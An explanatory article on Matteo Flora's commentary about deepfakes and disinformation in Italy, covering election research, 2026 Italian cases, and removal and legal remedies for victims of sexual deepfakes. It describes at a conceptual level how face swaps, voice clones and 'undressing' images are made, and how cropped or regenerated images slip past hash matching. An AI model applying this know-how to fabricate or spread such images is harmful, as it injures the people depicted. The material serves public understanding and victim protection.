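# Matteo Flora on deepfakes, AI disinformation and public debate

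## Who Matteo Flora is and what he means by a deepfake

Matteo Flora is an Italian entrepreneur, lecturer and broadcaster who works on digital reputation and comments on technology policy for a general audience. He founded The Fool, a company that manages online reputations, and co-founded 42 Law Firm. He also founded Permesso Negato ("permission denied"), an association that helps people when others share their intimate images without consent. His subjects include deepfakes and disinformation. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something that never happened. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others. It includes some deepfakes, but much of it involves no AI.

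Deepfakes first appeared in 2017, according to Azzali and Ellecosta (2024) in *La questione deepfake in Italia*. The first to become famous in Italy was an openly fake video of Matteo Renzi, a former prime minister, which the satirical television show *Striscia la Notizia* broadcast in September 2019. *Deepfake. La mutazione (tecnologica e culturale) del virus dei disordini informativi* described it as the only celebrated Italian case at the time. Seven years later, on 5 October 2026, the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, applied to the EU's intellectual property office for protection against AI copies of her voice, according to Zitelli (2026) in *Il problema di Giorgia Meloni con gli audio deepfake è decisamente reale*. For the application she recorded a four-second clip in which she says "Io sono Giorgia Meloni" twice.

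### His work and his interests

The Org's business profile *Matteo Flora* lists him as founder and board director of The Fool and dates the company to 2008. An older profile from the Hermes Center, a digital-rights group that lists Flora as a founding member, describes the company's product as software for online reputation, moderation and protecting intellectual property. It also mentions his work in computer forensics and as an expert witness. In 2012 the US State Department chose him for its visitor programme for future leaders.

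The science festival Trieste Next, where Flora joined a panel in September 2025, listed him as an adjunct lecturer at three institutions: the European School of Economics (AI and superintelligence safety), the University of Pavia (corporate reputation) and the design school IAAD (generative AI). It also listed him as the presenter of "Intelligenze Artificiali" on the news channel TgCom24 and "Ciao Internet!", a technology-policy show on YouTube. The YouTube show reached episode 1,545 in spring 2026 (Flora, 2026). Adjunct posts are teaching contracts, so they are good evidence that he knows the field professionally but weaker evidence that he has researched how generative models work.

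Permesso Negato gives victims technical and legal help. The news agency AGI (2020) quoted Flora as the association's founder on 2 May 2020, and Martelli names him as its president in *Sextortion, online sexual extortion is on the rise*, an article with figures up to August 2025. The association's work gives Flora evidence for his commentary. When AGI quoted him, police had just identified the administrators of Telegram groups that traded intimate images, in an operation they called "Drop the revenge!". Flora objected that the channels the press had named most often were still open and working, and that his association had counted two million users in all.

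Flora's companies sell reputation and legal services, and people harmed online are among the natural customers for both. He therefore sees many cases directly, but he also has a commercial interest in the problem he warns about. *Violenza di Genere Online* (Monte, 2025), a guide for employers, credits Monte as both vice-president of the charity Permesso Negato and a partner in 42 Law Firm. Readers should know that the charity and the firm share senior people when Flora recommends that victims get professional help, though this is not evidence that the charity steers victims towards paid services.

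Permesso Negato received donations from Meta and Google between 2022 and 2024. In *Delibera n. 299/25/CONS* (2025), Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, made the association a "trusted flagger", which means EU law requires platforms to give priority to its reports of illegal content. AGCOM concluded that the donations came without conditions and did not influence which content the association reports. Still, it considered their share of the association's income large enough to need constant monitoring, and it ordered a quarterly statement on donations.

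In a March 2026 episode about New Mexico's case against Meta, Flora said the company's platforms had become criminal infrastructure. But in Martelli's article, he joins a Meta executive in promoting tools that Meta helped pay for. The donations do not seem to have stopped him from criticizing the company, but they are a reason to look for independent evidence when he praises a platform's tool.

Flora's vocabulary also overlaps with his company's business. Trieste Next presents his company, The Fool, as a leader in "Narrative Governance", and Flora uses the Italian equivalent, "Governo delle Narrative", as an analytical term on his show. In March 2026 he applied it to a referendum campaign. The Yes side had built its message on Enzo Tortora, an innocent man whom the courts had ruined, while the actor Fabrizio Gifuni was playing Tortora in a television series. Gifuni then announced that he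 would vote No. Flora concluded that a campaign should never build its message on something it does not control. This is a sensible reading of the episode, and it also roughly describes what his company sells.

### Where his views come from

Flora's views appear in interviews, press quotations, talks, articles and his own show, and these sources are not equally reliable. He explains his reasoning in his own words in a long interview with the magazine MOW, from the early phase of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Martelli's article also quotes him at length, but its English version is a machine translation, so it is more reliable for his meaning than for his exact wording.

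The episode descriptions of "Ciao Internet!" show when Flora took up a subject. They contain less about his arguments because they are short advertisements, with capital letters in the title, a dramatic claim and a closing question. They use this style even though Flora, in the MOW interview, blamed journalists for losing their authority by chasing clicks. They also include links to his AI course and an address for advertisers.

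Second-hand accounts are even weaker evidence. In *Matteo Flora*, NicolaSobieski reports Flora's warning that a new version of Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over Facebook data and political campaigning, is already under way, but mostly in the summariser's words. Zazoom's *Deepfake e immagini intime diffuse senza consenso* (2026) relays a November 2026 article from a school-news site in which Flora explains how to defend victims.

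The casework is the most distinctive material. In *Non-consensual pornography and victim blaming*, Flora and Beckman drew on more than eighteen months of it to describe the kinds of help victims needed and the psychological consequences they suffered. Such records show in detail what happens to victims, but they are a weak guide to how common the harm is because they cover only people who asked for help. Martelli reports that the association recorded almost 400 cases of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) in 2024, up from a few dozen in 2020, with men making up 91% of victims. Some of that growth must reflect an increase in the crime, but some may be due to a young association becoming better known, and the figures cannot separate the two.

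AI appears only in Flora's later statements. In May 2020 he was talking about Telegram groups and leaked pictures. In the MOW interview he discussed propaganda at length without mentioning AI. By 2025 he was telling Martelli that language models let foreign blackmailers write in perfect Italian, and that software could handle thousands of conversations before a criminal took over the promising ones. In November 2026 the school-news site put deepfakes in the headline of its article on his advice. Four sources are limited evidence, but they suggest that Flora came to deepfakes from two older problems, the abuse of real images and the distortion of real events, rather than from the technology.

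### How people make deepfakes

Flora does not define "deepfake" in either the MOW interview or Martelli's article. The nearest thing to a working definition is the remit of his association. AGCOM's decision lists sexual deepfakes made without consent alongside leaked intimate images and sextortion. That grouping makes consent the test. A fabricated nude wrongs the person shown even if every viewer knows it is fake, whereas the harm of a fake political speech depends on deceiving people.

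Deepfake techniques came out of ordinary research on generative models. Grillo's *Deepfake and Generative AI* (2025) lists the main families as autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models.

The classic face swap uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. To put Anna's face on Bea's body, a forger collects many pictures of both women, and software crops and aligns the faces. One shared encoder, E, compresses all of them, while two separate decoders learn to rebuild the faces, one for Anna and one for Bea. Because both women's pictures pass through the same encoder, its numbers come to describe what varies in any face, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the light. Anna's decoder, D<sub>A</sub>, learns the features peculiar to her. To make the swap, the forger encodes a frame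 x of Bea and rebuilds it with Anna's decoder, which gives D<sub>A</sub>(E(x)), an image of Anna's face with Bea's expression. Software blends the result into the frame and repeats the process for the whole video. A GAN can sharpen the picture by adding a second network trained to distinguish fakes from photographs, and training the first to produce fakes that the second misclassifies. Newer tools have already learned from huge numbers of faces and can work from a single photograph.

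Teaching slides from Sapienza University of Rome separate face swapping from re-enactment, where the person in the video stays the same and only the expressions change. Face2Face, a 2016 system, fits a 3D model of the face to ordinary video, transfers an actor's expressions to that model and renders the altered face back into the video. Re-enactment suits political fakes better than face swapping because the forger can keep the real podium, suit and flag and change only the mouth movements.

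Voice cloning needs less material. The software turns a short recording into a numerical profile of the voice, covering its pitch, timbre and accent. A model trained on many speakers uses that profile and a written text to predict how the sound should change from moment to moment, and a final stage converts the prediction into audible speech. Alternatively, an actor speaks the lines and the software replaces the voice, keeping the words and timing. The forger can use the result alone, as a phone call or voice message, or lay it over authentic footage and adjust the lips to match. Audio alone also gives the listener less to inspect, because there are no hands, shadows or teeth that might look odd.

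A fully generated video contains no original footage. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to real pictures or clips. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description or a reference photograph. Video models process many frames together so that a face stays the same from one moment to the next. The method can also replace just one region of an existing photograph, which is how "undressing" apps fabricate nude images of clothed people.

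Whether a generated video counts as a deepfake depends on whom it shows. *La rete di stand-up comedian create con l'IA* (Capoccia, 2026) describes hundreds of clips in which AI-generated young American women perform stand-up comedy. Their jokes often come from real comedians, and the accounts direct viewers to paid adult sites. The clips can mislead viewers and take other people's work, but they fall outside the definition because no real person appears to say something she did not say. If the makers had used a real comedian's face, the clips would be deepfakes.

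Until a couple of years ago, a careful viewer could often spot a fake by a misplaced detail or a flaw in the voice. *La sfida per l'integrità dei contenuti digitali* (2026), from the Italian research foundation FBK, acknowledges that this has become much harder.

### Real clips, false stories

A real clip can mislead just as well. Someone can cut the sentence before the shocking one, slow a speaker down until he sounds drunk, or post footage of an old war as if it were from this morning. People often call these clips "cheapfakes". In *Superstrato*, a thesis on people and AI, Chiappini (2023) places them at the root of the deepfake phenomenon. A deepfake recording is itself false, and an expert may find traces of synthesis in it. When a real clip has a false caption, the footage is authentic, so a fact-checker has to find the original and establish when and where it was filmed.

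Flora was talking about this older kind of deception when he discussed Ukraine with MOW, but he used the word "misinformation" in an unusual sense. Disinformation usually means a falsehood spread knowingly, and misinformation means one spread by someone who sincerely believes it. Flora used *misinformazione* for taking events that really happened and giving them a different interpretation, and he said that all sides in the war were doing this more than they were inventing things. Much of what he called misinformation was deliberate, and where it misled people the usual word for it is disinformation. A reader who applied the standard definitions to his remark could wrongly conclude that the warring governments were honestly mistaken.

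He also argued that fake news has always existed and so was not the real problem. His examples were the remark about brioche falsely attributed to Marie Antoinette and the forged imperial bequest to the Catholic Church. He thought the ability to check news had changed. The press had given up its role as gatekeeper and was itself relying on social media for much of its news from the war. He reduced propaganda to four steps, none of which requires a fabricated recording: try to convince people, and if that fails, confuse them, then frighten them, then ridicule them.

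The distinction also matters for his later remarks on AI. The sextortion he described to Martelli needs only an AI-generated chat and a few pre-recorded images. It is AI-assisted fraud, but it involves a deepfake only if the blackmailer also fabricates a real person's picture or voice. The Renzi video was a deepfake but hardly disinformation, since the programme told its viewers that it was fake. If someone cut out that admission and passed the video off as real, it would become disinformation, and a viewer who believed it and forwarded it to friends would be spreading misinformation.

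## Judging the threat to elections and public trust

Flora thinks the damage begins years before a fake appears. In the MOW interview he described strategies, in place since 2015, that used money and opinion-makers to create artificial political consensus. Russian operations, he said, had spent years preparing people to oppose first vaccines and then the Atlantic alliance. In his view, when a crisis comes, people accept whatever best fits their prejudices. Social media deliver it faster than official statements do, without an editor, and a charismatic speaker makes it more believable. If he is right, a forger does not need an especially good fake, because much of the audience already wants to believe it.

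He made a similar point in April 2026 about *Pragmata*, a video game that some people praised as a hymn to fatherhood and others accused of sexualising minors. In an episode of his show listed on Audible (2026), Flora argued that both camps saw in the game what confirmed their beliefs.

Flora's most alarming claim is his warning about a new Cambridge Analytica, made on Mario Moroni's podcast *Il Caffettino*. According to NicolaSobieski's summary, he argues that everyone's data flows to a few huge collectors, and he mentions Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Campaigners can use this data to choose political messages for a particular group or person. Algorithms then amplify what people already want to see, and Flora warns that the public will notice only when it is too late.

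Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality-quiz app. It sold voter profiling and targeted advertising to campaigns, including Donald Trump's in 2016. Nobody has shown that its profiling changed a measurable number of votes. In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator concluded that the company's methods were mostly standard and that its staff had doubted their accuracy.

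At the time, many commentators took Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch at face value. An opinion piece in La Voce di New York (2018) argued that social networks, AI and behavioural psychology could together produce a control panel for steering minds, and that the company had already built it. The precedent supports Flora's warning if he means that companies are again collecting personal data on a huge scale for purposes people do not understand, but it is weak evidence if he means that someone has a system that can change how people vote, because Cambridge Analytica probably did not have one.

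Flora's fellow speakers at Trieste Next included Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Giulia Pozzi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The festival published the list of speakers but not what Flora said.

Warnings about AI and elections often claim that fakes deceive voters, that data-driven targeting changes votes, and that fakes make people doubt what is true. Each of these claims could be true without the others. Flora, who told MOW that fake news had never been the real problem, puts the least weight on the first.

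### Do fakes deceive voters?

In the best-known early experiment, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. In the original, the comedian Jordan Peele appears partway through and reveals that he is supplying the voice. One group saw a four-second clip containing the insult, another a 26-second clip without the reveal, and a third the whole video. The researchers then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the video.

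Only about one participant in six believed that he had. Many more were unsure. The share was 35% among those who saw the four-second clip, 37% among those who saw the 26-second clip, and 28% among those who saw the reveal. The video was already famous and is crude by current standards. The experiment also had no group that saw no video, so it cannot show how many people would have given the wrong answer without seeing it.

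Later fakes deceived more people. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, tested 5,750 Americans with invented political scandals. Nearly half believed the deepfake videos, but about as many believed the same scandals presented as text or audio. AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026), an overview of the research, also concludes that deepfakes can mislead people, but not necessarily more than written news or pictures taken out of context.

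Deepfake technology has improved since those experiments, and better tools should fool more people who are looking for flaws. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives some support for this. In its five experiments, with 2,215 participants, people had more trouble recognising a fake speech when software had produced the voice than when an actor had. But in the earlier experiments, a written headline, which has no visual realism, deceived as many people as the videos did. A story's plausibility seems to matter at least as much as the quality of the forgery, which fits Flora's view that people believe what suits them.

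In June 2024, around the European elections, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Come riconoscere i contenuti generati dall’IA o alterati digitalmente* (2024) put AI-made falsehoods at a small percentage of the claims that professional fact-checkers examined. Meta paid for the project, and most of the network's members expected the problem to grow. The figure is a reasonable baseline for 2024 but a poor guide to an Italian campaign now, because it is more than two years old and the tools have since become much cheaper and better.

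### Does targeting change votes?

The largest test of AI persuasion so far suggests that personal data adds very little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared them with people no chatbot had tried to persuade.

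To test personalisation, the researchers gave some models information about the participant or trained them to use it. This added an average of 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, far less than other methods did. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. A system that combined the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, but nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate. More than a third of the effect of an ordinary conversation remained a month later.

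These were opinions about issues, and the participants had agreed to have a political conversation, which most voters would not do. *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to voting, though it measured stated preferences rather than actual votes. During the 2024 American campaign, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

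Targeting can still make political advertising more persuasive. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg, Hewitt and colleagues tested many political advertisements in advance and used the results to decide which one to show each American participant. In one of their two studies, this method was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, although the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested. They found no further gain from matching advertisements to more than one personal characteristic. A campaign can learn a single characteristic, such as a voter's party or age group, without collecting their full online history.

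This evidence counts against the Cambridge Analytica comparison as a theory of elections. It suggests that the danger is a persuasive chatbot giving millions of people much the same misleading argument. In NicolaSobieski's summary, Flora also says that his work on narratives is about shifting the perception of whole masses rather than changing one person's mind. That remark fits the evidence better than the warning about targeted narratives does.

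His own show has covered something more likely to have influence on that scale. In an April 2026 episode on Audible, he argued that AI Overviews, the AI answers above Google's search results, had turned the company from a curator of information into a publisher. He put their error rate at 9%, which he calculated as tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The errors are unintentional, so they are not disinformation, and they require no profile of the reader, but they could still mislead more voters than any forger. However, the error rate covers all searches, so it does not show how often the answers about politics are wrong.

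### Do fakes make people doubt what is true?

Flora has more support here. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, people whom the video left uncertain reported less trust in news on social media. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect would be, because the researchers could randomly assign the videos but not the uncertainty. AlgoSoc's overview cites later experiments and field studies in which people who had seen deepfakes rated genuine news lower too.

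Warnings can have the same effect. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help them pick out the fakes, and it made them more likely to dismiss real videos as fake. Flora and others who warn the public about deepfakes professionally need to take this result into account.

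Once people know that fakes are possible, politicians can exploit the doubt by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the advantage gained this way the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of real scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians involved. False claims that the story was misinformation won back some support, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. The claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media. They may be becoming more effective against video as fakes improve, but the experiments did not test this.

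People do not always turn away from journalism when they trust it less. Campante, Durante, Hagemeister and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to show a random group of its readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI images. Those readers' trust in news fell slightly, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and their trust in the newspaper itself also fell. Yet their daily visits to the paper's site rose by 2.5%, and five months later 1.1% more of them were still subscribers, because cancellations had fallen by about a third.

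This supports a view Flora gave at a journalism panel in November 2023. According to VareseNews' *Il prossimo ruolo del giornalismo?* (2023), he thought journalists should now select information more than supply it, because machines could not yet filter out the noise. To explain why the noise would grow, he described a freelance writer he knew who was paid four euros an article and used AI to turn one story into 30 versions, in his own style, for different papers. Flora could not bring himself to blame him. The German readers behaved as though they wanted this kind of filter, but they already read a serious newspaper, and people who have given up on the press might react differently.

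Italian officials and experts share much of Flora's worry about trust. *La disinformazione come minaccia per la democrazia in Italia* (Affuso and Coco, 2026) draws on 12 interviews from 2023 and 2025 with academics, journalists, analysts and people in government and defence. The interviewees described disinformation as a permanent threat that is hard to trace to its source and weakens the credibility of institutions. The defence minister's office originally commissioned the research. It examined how these people see the problem, not what disinformation does to public opinion, so it cannot show that Flora's diagnosis is correct.

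### Three Italian fakes of 2026

In early May 2026, AI images of the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, circulated online, including one of her sitting on a bed in lingerie. Their creator is unknown. Meloni accused "some zealous opponent" of passing them off as real and blurred the person's name in her post. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Giorgia Meloni warns of 'dangerous' deepfakes* (2026) traced the account to a Facebook user in Naples with 2,300 followers, who often posted AI-made material.

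Nobody has counted how many people believed the images. Meloni corrected them herself on 5 May by posting one on her official profiles with a warning to "verify before believing, and believe before sharing". The images later disappeared from the Naples account. Her post almost certainly reached far more people than that account did, so most Italians probably saw the picture with her correction attached. That limits the deception but not the sexual humiliation, and Meloni pointed out that many other victims cannot defend themselves as she can. Flora, who was recovering from a serious motorcycle accident, released two episodes in the nine days after her post, and neither was about the images.

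The second fake came from Roberto Vannacci, a former general who leads the party Futuro Nazionale. To promote a petition, he posted an AI video on Instagram under his own name in which President Sergio Mattarella pardons Mario Roggero, a jeweller convicted of killing two robbers. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Misrepresents Italian President in Political Campaign*, an entry in its database of AI incidents, classifies the video as having harmed communities and broken a political pact against AI misinformation. But the entry, whose text is AI-generated, identifies nobody who was misled and mentions no correction. Viewers who knew about the petition could have taken the scene as a wish, but someone who saw only the clip could have taken it as news, which would have been a serious mistake because only the president can grant a pardon in Italy.

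Another of Vannacci's videos, from July 2026, was unlikely to fool anyone. It showed him as a Roman emperor with Meloni at his side, and he called for the execution of opposition politicians bound in the arena below. Il Foglio's *Meloni on Vannacci’s AI video* (2026) reported that Meloni objected to being included without her knowledge and said politics should never be about intimidation. Her complaint did not depend on anyone believing the video, so a test based only on whether voters were deceived would miss it.

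In the third case, a fake video showed Vannacci having dinner with his opponent Elly Schlein, the leader of the centre-left Democratic Party. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Italian Political Leaders* records that the video circulated on social media and that Schlein publicly denied the dinner and warned of the risk to elections. It does not identify who made the video or how many people believed it. A private dinner is less absurd than a scene in a Roman arena, since politicians do sometimes meet their opponents in private, so the video was worth denying. But voters have to take Schlein's word over what they have seen, and a politician who really had been at such a dinner could issue the same denial.

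These cases show that the problem has become routine, but none shows that a fake changed a vote, and nobody seems to have measured whether one did. Il Giornale's *Moratoria contro i deepfake* (2026) reported that Meloni warned about AI disinformation again in September. In November, a false photograph of the foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, in a red "Make America great again" cap was in the news, according to Modica's *Ai, falsa foto Tajani in versione Maga* (2026).

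### Russian and Iranian campaigns

Foreign campaigns look more like the patient preparation that Flora described to MOW. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence operations, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments drew little attention.

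The more successful parts of both campaigns relied on the credibility of a research centre or a news outlet. AI made the material cheaper to produce but could not give it an audience, and comments with no institution behind them mostly failed. This supports Flora's emphasis on gatekeepers more than it supports fears about realistic video. However, OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, and an official denial or a published article is evidence that a campaign reached people, not that it persuaded them.

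Banning ChatGPT accounts may also achieve less than closing Telegram groups, which Flora discussed with MOW. He thought closing groups worked in the short term because a group of 100,000 people rarely regains all its members when it reopens. An operator who loses a ChatGPT account keeps the audience, the front organisation and the invented journalists, and needs only another model to write the text.

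## Responding when a fake is already circulating

In November 2026 Flora spoke at the Stati Generali della Scuola Digitale, a digital education conference held in Varese from 12 to 14 November. According to Zazoom's summary, the talk started from the experience of victims, for whom the spread of an intimate image can matter more than whether it is real or fake. Francesco Sacco, who teaches digital economy at SDA Bocconi, moderated the discussion, which covered what students, families, teachers and school heads can do straight away. According to the headline, Flora explained why the first hours are decisive.

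In his interview with Martelli, Flora recommended involving people the victim trusts, offering psychological help quickly and blocking copies on many platforms at once. The summary does not list the steps he recommended in Varese. The advice below on evidence, official reports and police complaints comes from public authorities, lawyers and platforms, not from Flora.

### The first hours

According to the Polizia di Stato (2020), only a prompt complaint can limit an image's spread, because removing it for good once it is online is difficult and perhaps impossible. Flora gave Martelli a psychological reason for urgency, citing an Australian study in which more than half of sextortion victims thought of suicide as their first reaction. He compared the later effects to post-traumatic stress. His association therefore has psychologists available at short notice. The study concerned blackmail,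 so the figure may not apply to a girl whose classmates are sharing a fabricated nude, but a school should still check on her safety before it does any paperwork.

Flora also told Martelli that campaigns should address the victim's friends and relatives, because the victim is often paralysed. Friends who know what to do can direct the victim to the right tools. Two recent Italian cases support him. At a high school in Bologna, two pupils told the management that a classmate had sent them pornographic images with the faces of other pupils, according to Zazoom's *Ritocca con l'Ai delle foto porno con il viso delle compagne* (2026). In Gragnano, near Naples, a boy secretly photographed a girl and used AI to make her appear undressed, and the picture reached a class chat. Her parents went to the authorities, according to Sky TG24's *Foto studentesse alterate con l'IA in chat di classe* (2026).

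An official leaflet from Regione Piemonte advises victims to break off contact with whoever is spreading the images and to delete nothing. It advises bystanders to offer support and report the abuse. Meta's *What to do if someone shares an intimate photo of me* recommends taking a screenshot of a post before reporting it. The order matters because a successful report also removes the evidence from view.

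Screenshots are riskier when the person shown is under 18. Italian law treats a realistic fabricated sexual image of a minor as virtual child pornography, and knowingly possessing one is an offence. A teacher or parent is safer writing down the sender, the group, the time and any link, leaving the messages on the phone that received them, and letting the police copy the picture.

### Getting copies removed

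Anyone can report an image to the platform that hosts it. Permesso Negato can also report it as a trusted flagger, a status that AGCOM granted for three years in December 2025. The platform still decides what to do, and EU law sets no deadline in hours. For a school case, Associazione Meter may be a better choice, since it is also on AGCOM's list of trusted flaggers and covers children and teenagers up to 18.

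American law is stricter about time. The Take It Down Act requires covered platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours, according to the US consumer regulator, the FTC. *Come segnalare immagini intime non consensuali*, from the dating app Hinge, describes this duty and adds that Hinge must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. That wording does not cover altered copies.

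Hash matching is meant to stop copies of a known file before anyone sees them, by letting platforms recognise the file from a short digital fingerprint called a hash. Adults can use a free service called StopNCII, and minors can use a separate one called Take It Down, which shares its name with the American law. The victim selects the picture on her phone, software there calculates the hash, and only the hash leaves the phone. Participating platforms then check it against the hashes of pictures people upload. StopNCII also accepts AI-made images, according to The Rakyat Post's *Here's A Tool To Help Victims Remove Leaked Nudes And Revenge Porn*.

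An image hash records a picture's broad pattern of light and dark. PDQ, a widely used method, turns this pattern into a string of 256 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, a platform counts the positions at which their strings differ and treats the pictures as the same if the count is below a limit, typically about 30. Resizing or compressing a photograph changes few positions, so the copy still matches. Cropping it, mirroring it or covering part of it can change many more. A platform could raise the limit to catch these copies, but it would then block more unrelated pictures.

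The person who made a fabricated image can also run the same photograph through the app again and get a different picture, whose hash nobody has registered.

Flora told Martelli that these tools must work across platforms, and that content blocked on one platform cannot reappear elsewhere. The first point is right, but the second is too optimistic. StopNCII had only 14 member platforms in August 2025, and other sites do not check its list.

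Private chats are a bigger gap for schools. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in the chat can read them, which prevents the company from comparing the pictures with a list of hashes. People exchange most intimate images privately, according to the police magazine Polizia Moderna. In a class chat, removal depends mainly on persuading classmates to delete their copies, which is another reason to involve friends early.

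Permesso Negato told AGCOM that it had sent several hundred reports to the main platforms and that about 75% had succeeded. Meta, TikTok and Aylo, which owns Pornhub, gave the best results. They remove images immediately and use hashes to block new copies. Google and YouTube, which require outside checks, were slower and accepted fewer reports. Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline reported more than 20,800 images in 2025 and got over 94% of them removed, according to SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025*. The two success rates may not be comparable, because the services may handle different material and count success differently. Both figures come from the organisations themselves, and neither covers copies that nobody found.

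### The Garante's urgent procedure

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Italy's data protection authority, can order a platform to act. Victims can use an urgent procedure if a sexually explicit image of them is already circulating or they have good reason to fear that someone will share one. Anyone over 14 can apply without a parent, according to the lawyers Curreli and D'Arena, and the authority must act within 48 hours of receiving the report. According to the Garante's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), victims can fill in the form online without a lawyer, and the authority sends platforms only hashes of the material.

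In 2024 the Garante received 823 such reports, almost three times as many as the year before, according to Carli and Gagliardi's *Privacy watchdog*. That figure counts requests for help rather than images removed.

An order from the Garante carries more weight than a charity's request. Permesso Negato told AGI that it had reported a set of groups to Telegram in February 2020 and that nothing had happened by May. At that point it counted 29 Italian groups sharing explicit material. In April 2023 the Garante ordered Telegram and Google to act immediately to stop the spread of explicit material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ruling in Italian data protection authority enforcement case on revenge porn*.

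The procedure is weaker for deepfakes because the law describes material "intended to remain private", which fits a leaked photograph better than a scene that never happened. Applying is free, so a victim should still do it, but she should contact the platform and the police without waiting for the answer.

### What the criminal law covers

Since 10 October 2025, Article 612-quater of Italy's Criminal Code has made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. The prosecution must prove that:

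- the accused passed on, published or otherwise spread images, videos or voices that someone had falsified or altered with AI;
- the person shown or imitated did not consent;
- the material could deceive people into thinking it was genuine;
- spreading it caused that person unjust harm.

The penalty is one to five years in prison. Making a fake and keeping it private does not amount to the offence, but forwarding one that someone else made can.

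The older Article 612-ter, which covers real intimate images, is harsher. It carries one to six years in prison and a fine of €5,000 to €15,000, according to a bill in the Camera dei Deputati (2025). Before the new article existed, prosecutors of deepfake cases had to use other offences, such as the unlawful processing of data about a person's sex life, which carries one to three years, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

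The requirement of deception fits poorly with sexual deepfakes, which do harm whether or not anyone believes them. A court could decide that a realistic picture was capable of deceiving even though the victim's classmates knew the truth, but a crude or labeled fake would be harder to prosecute under this article.

An adult victim usually has to file a formal complaint, called a *querela*, within three months if the image is a deepfake and six months if it is real. A tip through the police website is quicker but does not replace the complaint. Prosecutors can act without a complaint if the victim lacks legal capacity because of age or illness. They can also do so in cases of virtual child pornography. The head of a state school who learns of such a case at work must report it.

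Flora told Martelli that Italy's laws are strict enough but the authorities lack the capacity or resources to enforce them. He said cases often go forward only if they involve celebrities or end in tragedy. In Gragnano, however, the police identified a boy of 13 or 14, and Sky TG24 reported that the police were considering whether others had passed the image on. That case was unusually easy because the image was in a class chat and the boy admitted at once that he had made it. Sextortion gangs, by contrast, are often in distant countries, as Flora pointed out. Over four years, at least 133 of the people his association recorded paid blackmailers a total of more than €45,000, or roughly €340 each.

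Identifying the author may not lead to a conviction either. Italian courts cannot convict a child who was under 14 at the time, so the Gragnano boy's exact age matters. In another case, two 14-year-olds who shared fake pornographic images of their teachers avoided conviction by completing a rehabilitation programme, according to Zazoom's *Due studenti 14enni diffondono nelle chat di classe foto hard* (2026). The programme may be a sensible outcome for boys that age, but it does not remove the pictures from other people's phones.

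### An invented school case, hour by hour

Giulia, who is 15, and the other people in this illustration are invented. The timings show one reasonable order for the steps and are not an official timetable.

- **Monday, 8:10.** A fabricated nude of Giulia appears in a class chat with 23 members. Her friend Sara sees it first, forwards it to nobody, and goes with Giulia to a teacher.
- **8:30.** The teacher does not ask Sara to send the picture. She notes the sender, the group and the time, and asks Sara to leave the messages on her phone. Another adult whom Giulia trusts stays with her.
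- **9:00.** The head calls Giulia's parents and the police. Once the police have said what they need to keep, the head tells the class to stop sharing the image and delete any other copies.
- **11:30.** With her father beside her, Giulia registers the picture with Take It Down from her own phone. She then sends the Garante's form, so the authority has until 11:30 on Wednesday to act.
- **17:00.** A cropped copy appears on an anonymous Instagram account, and the registered hash does not catch it. Her father records the account name and link, reports the post and asks Associazione Meter to flag it. The police ask Instagram who opened the account.
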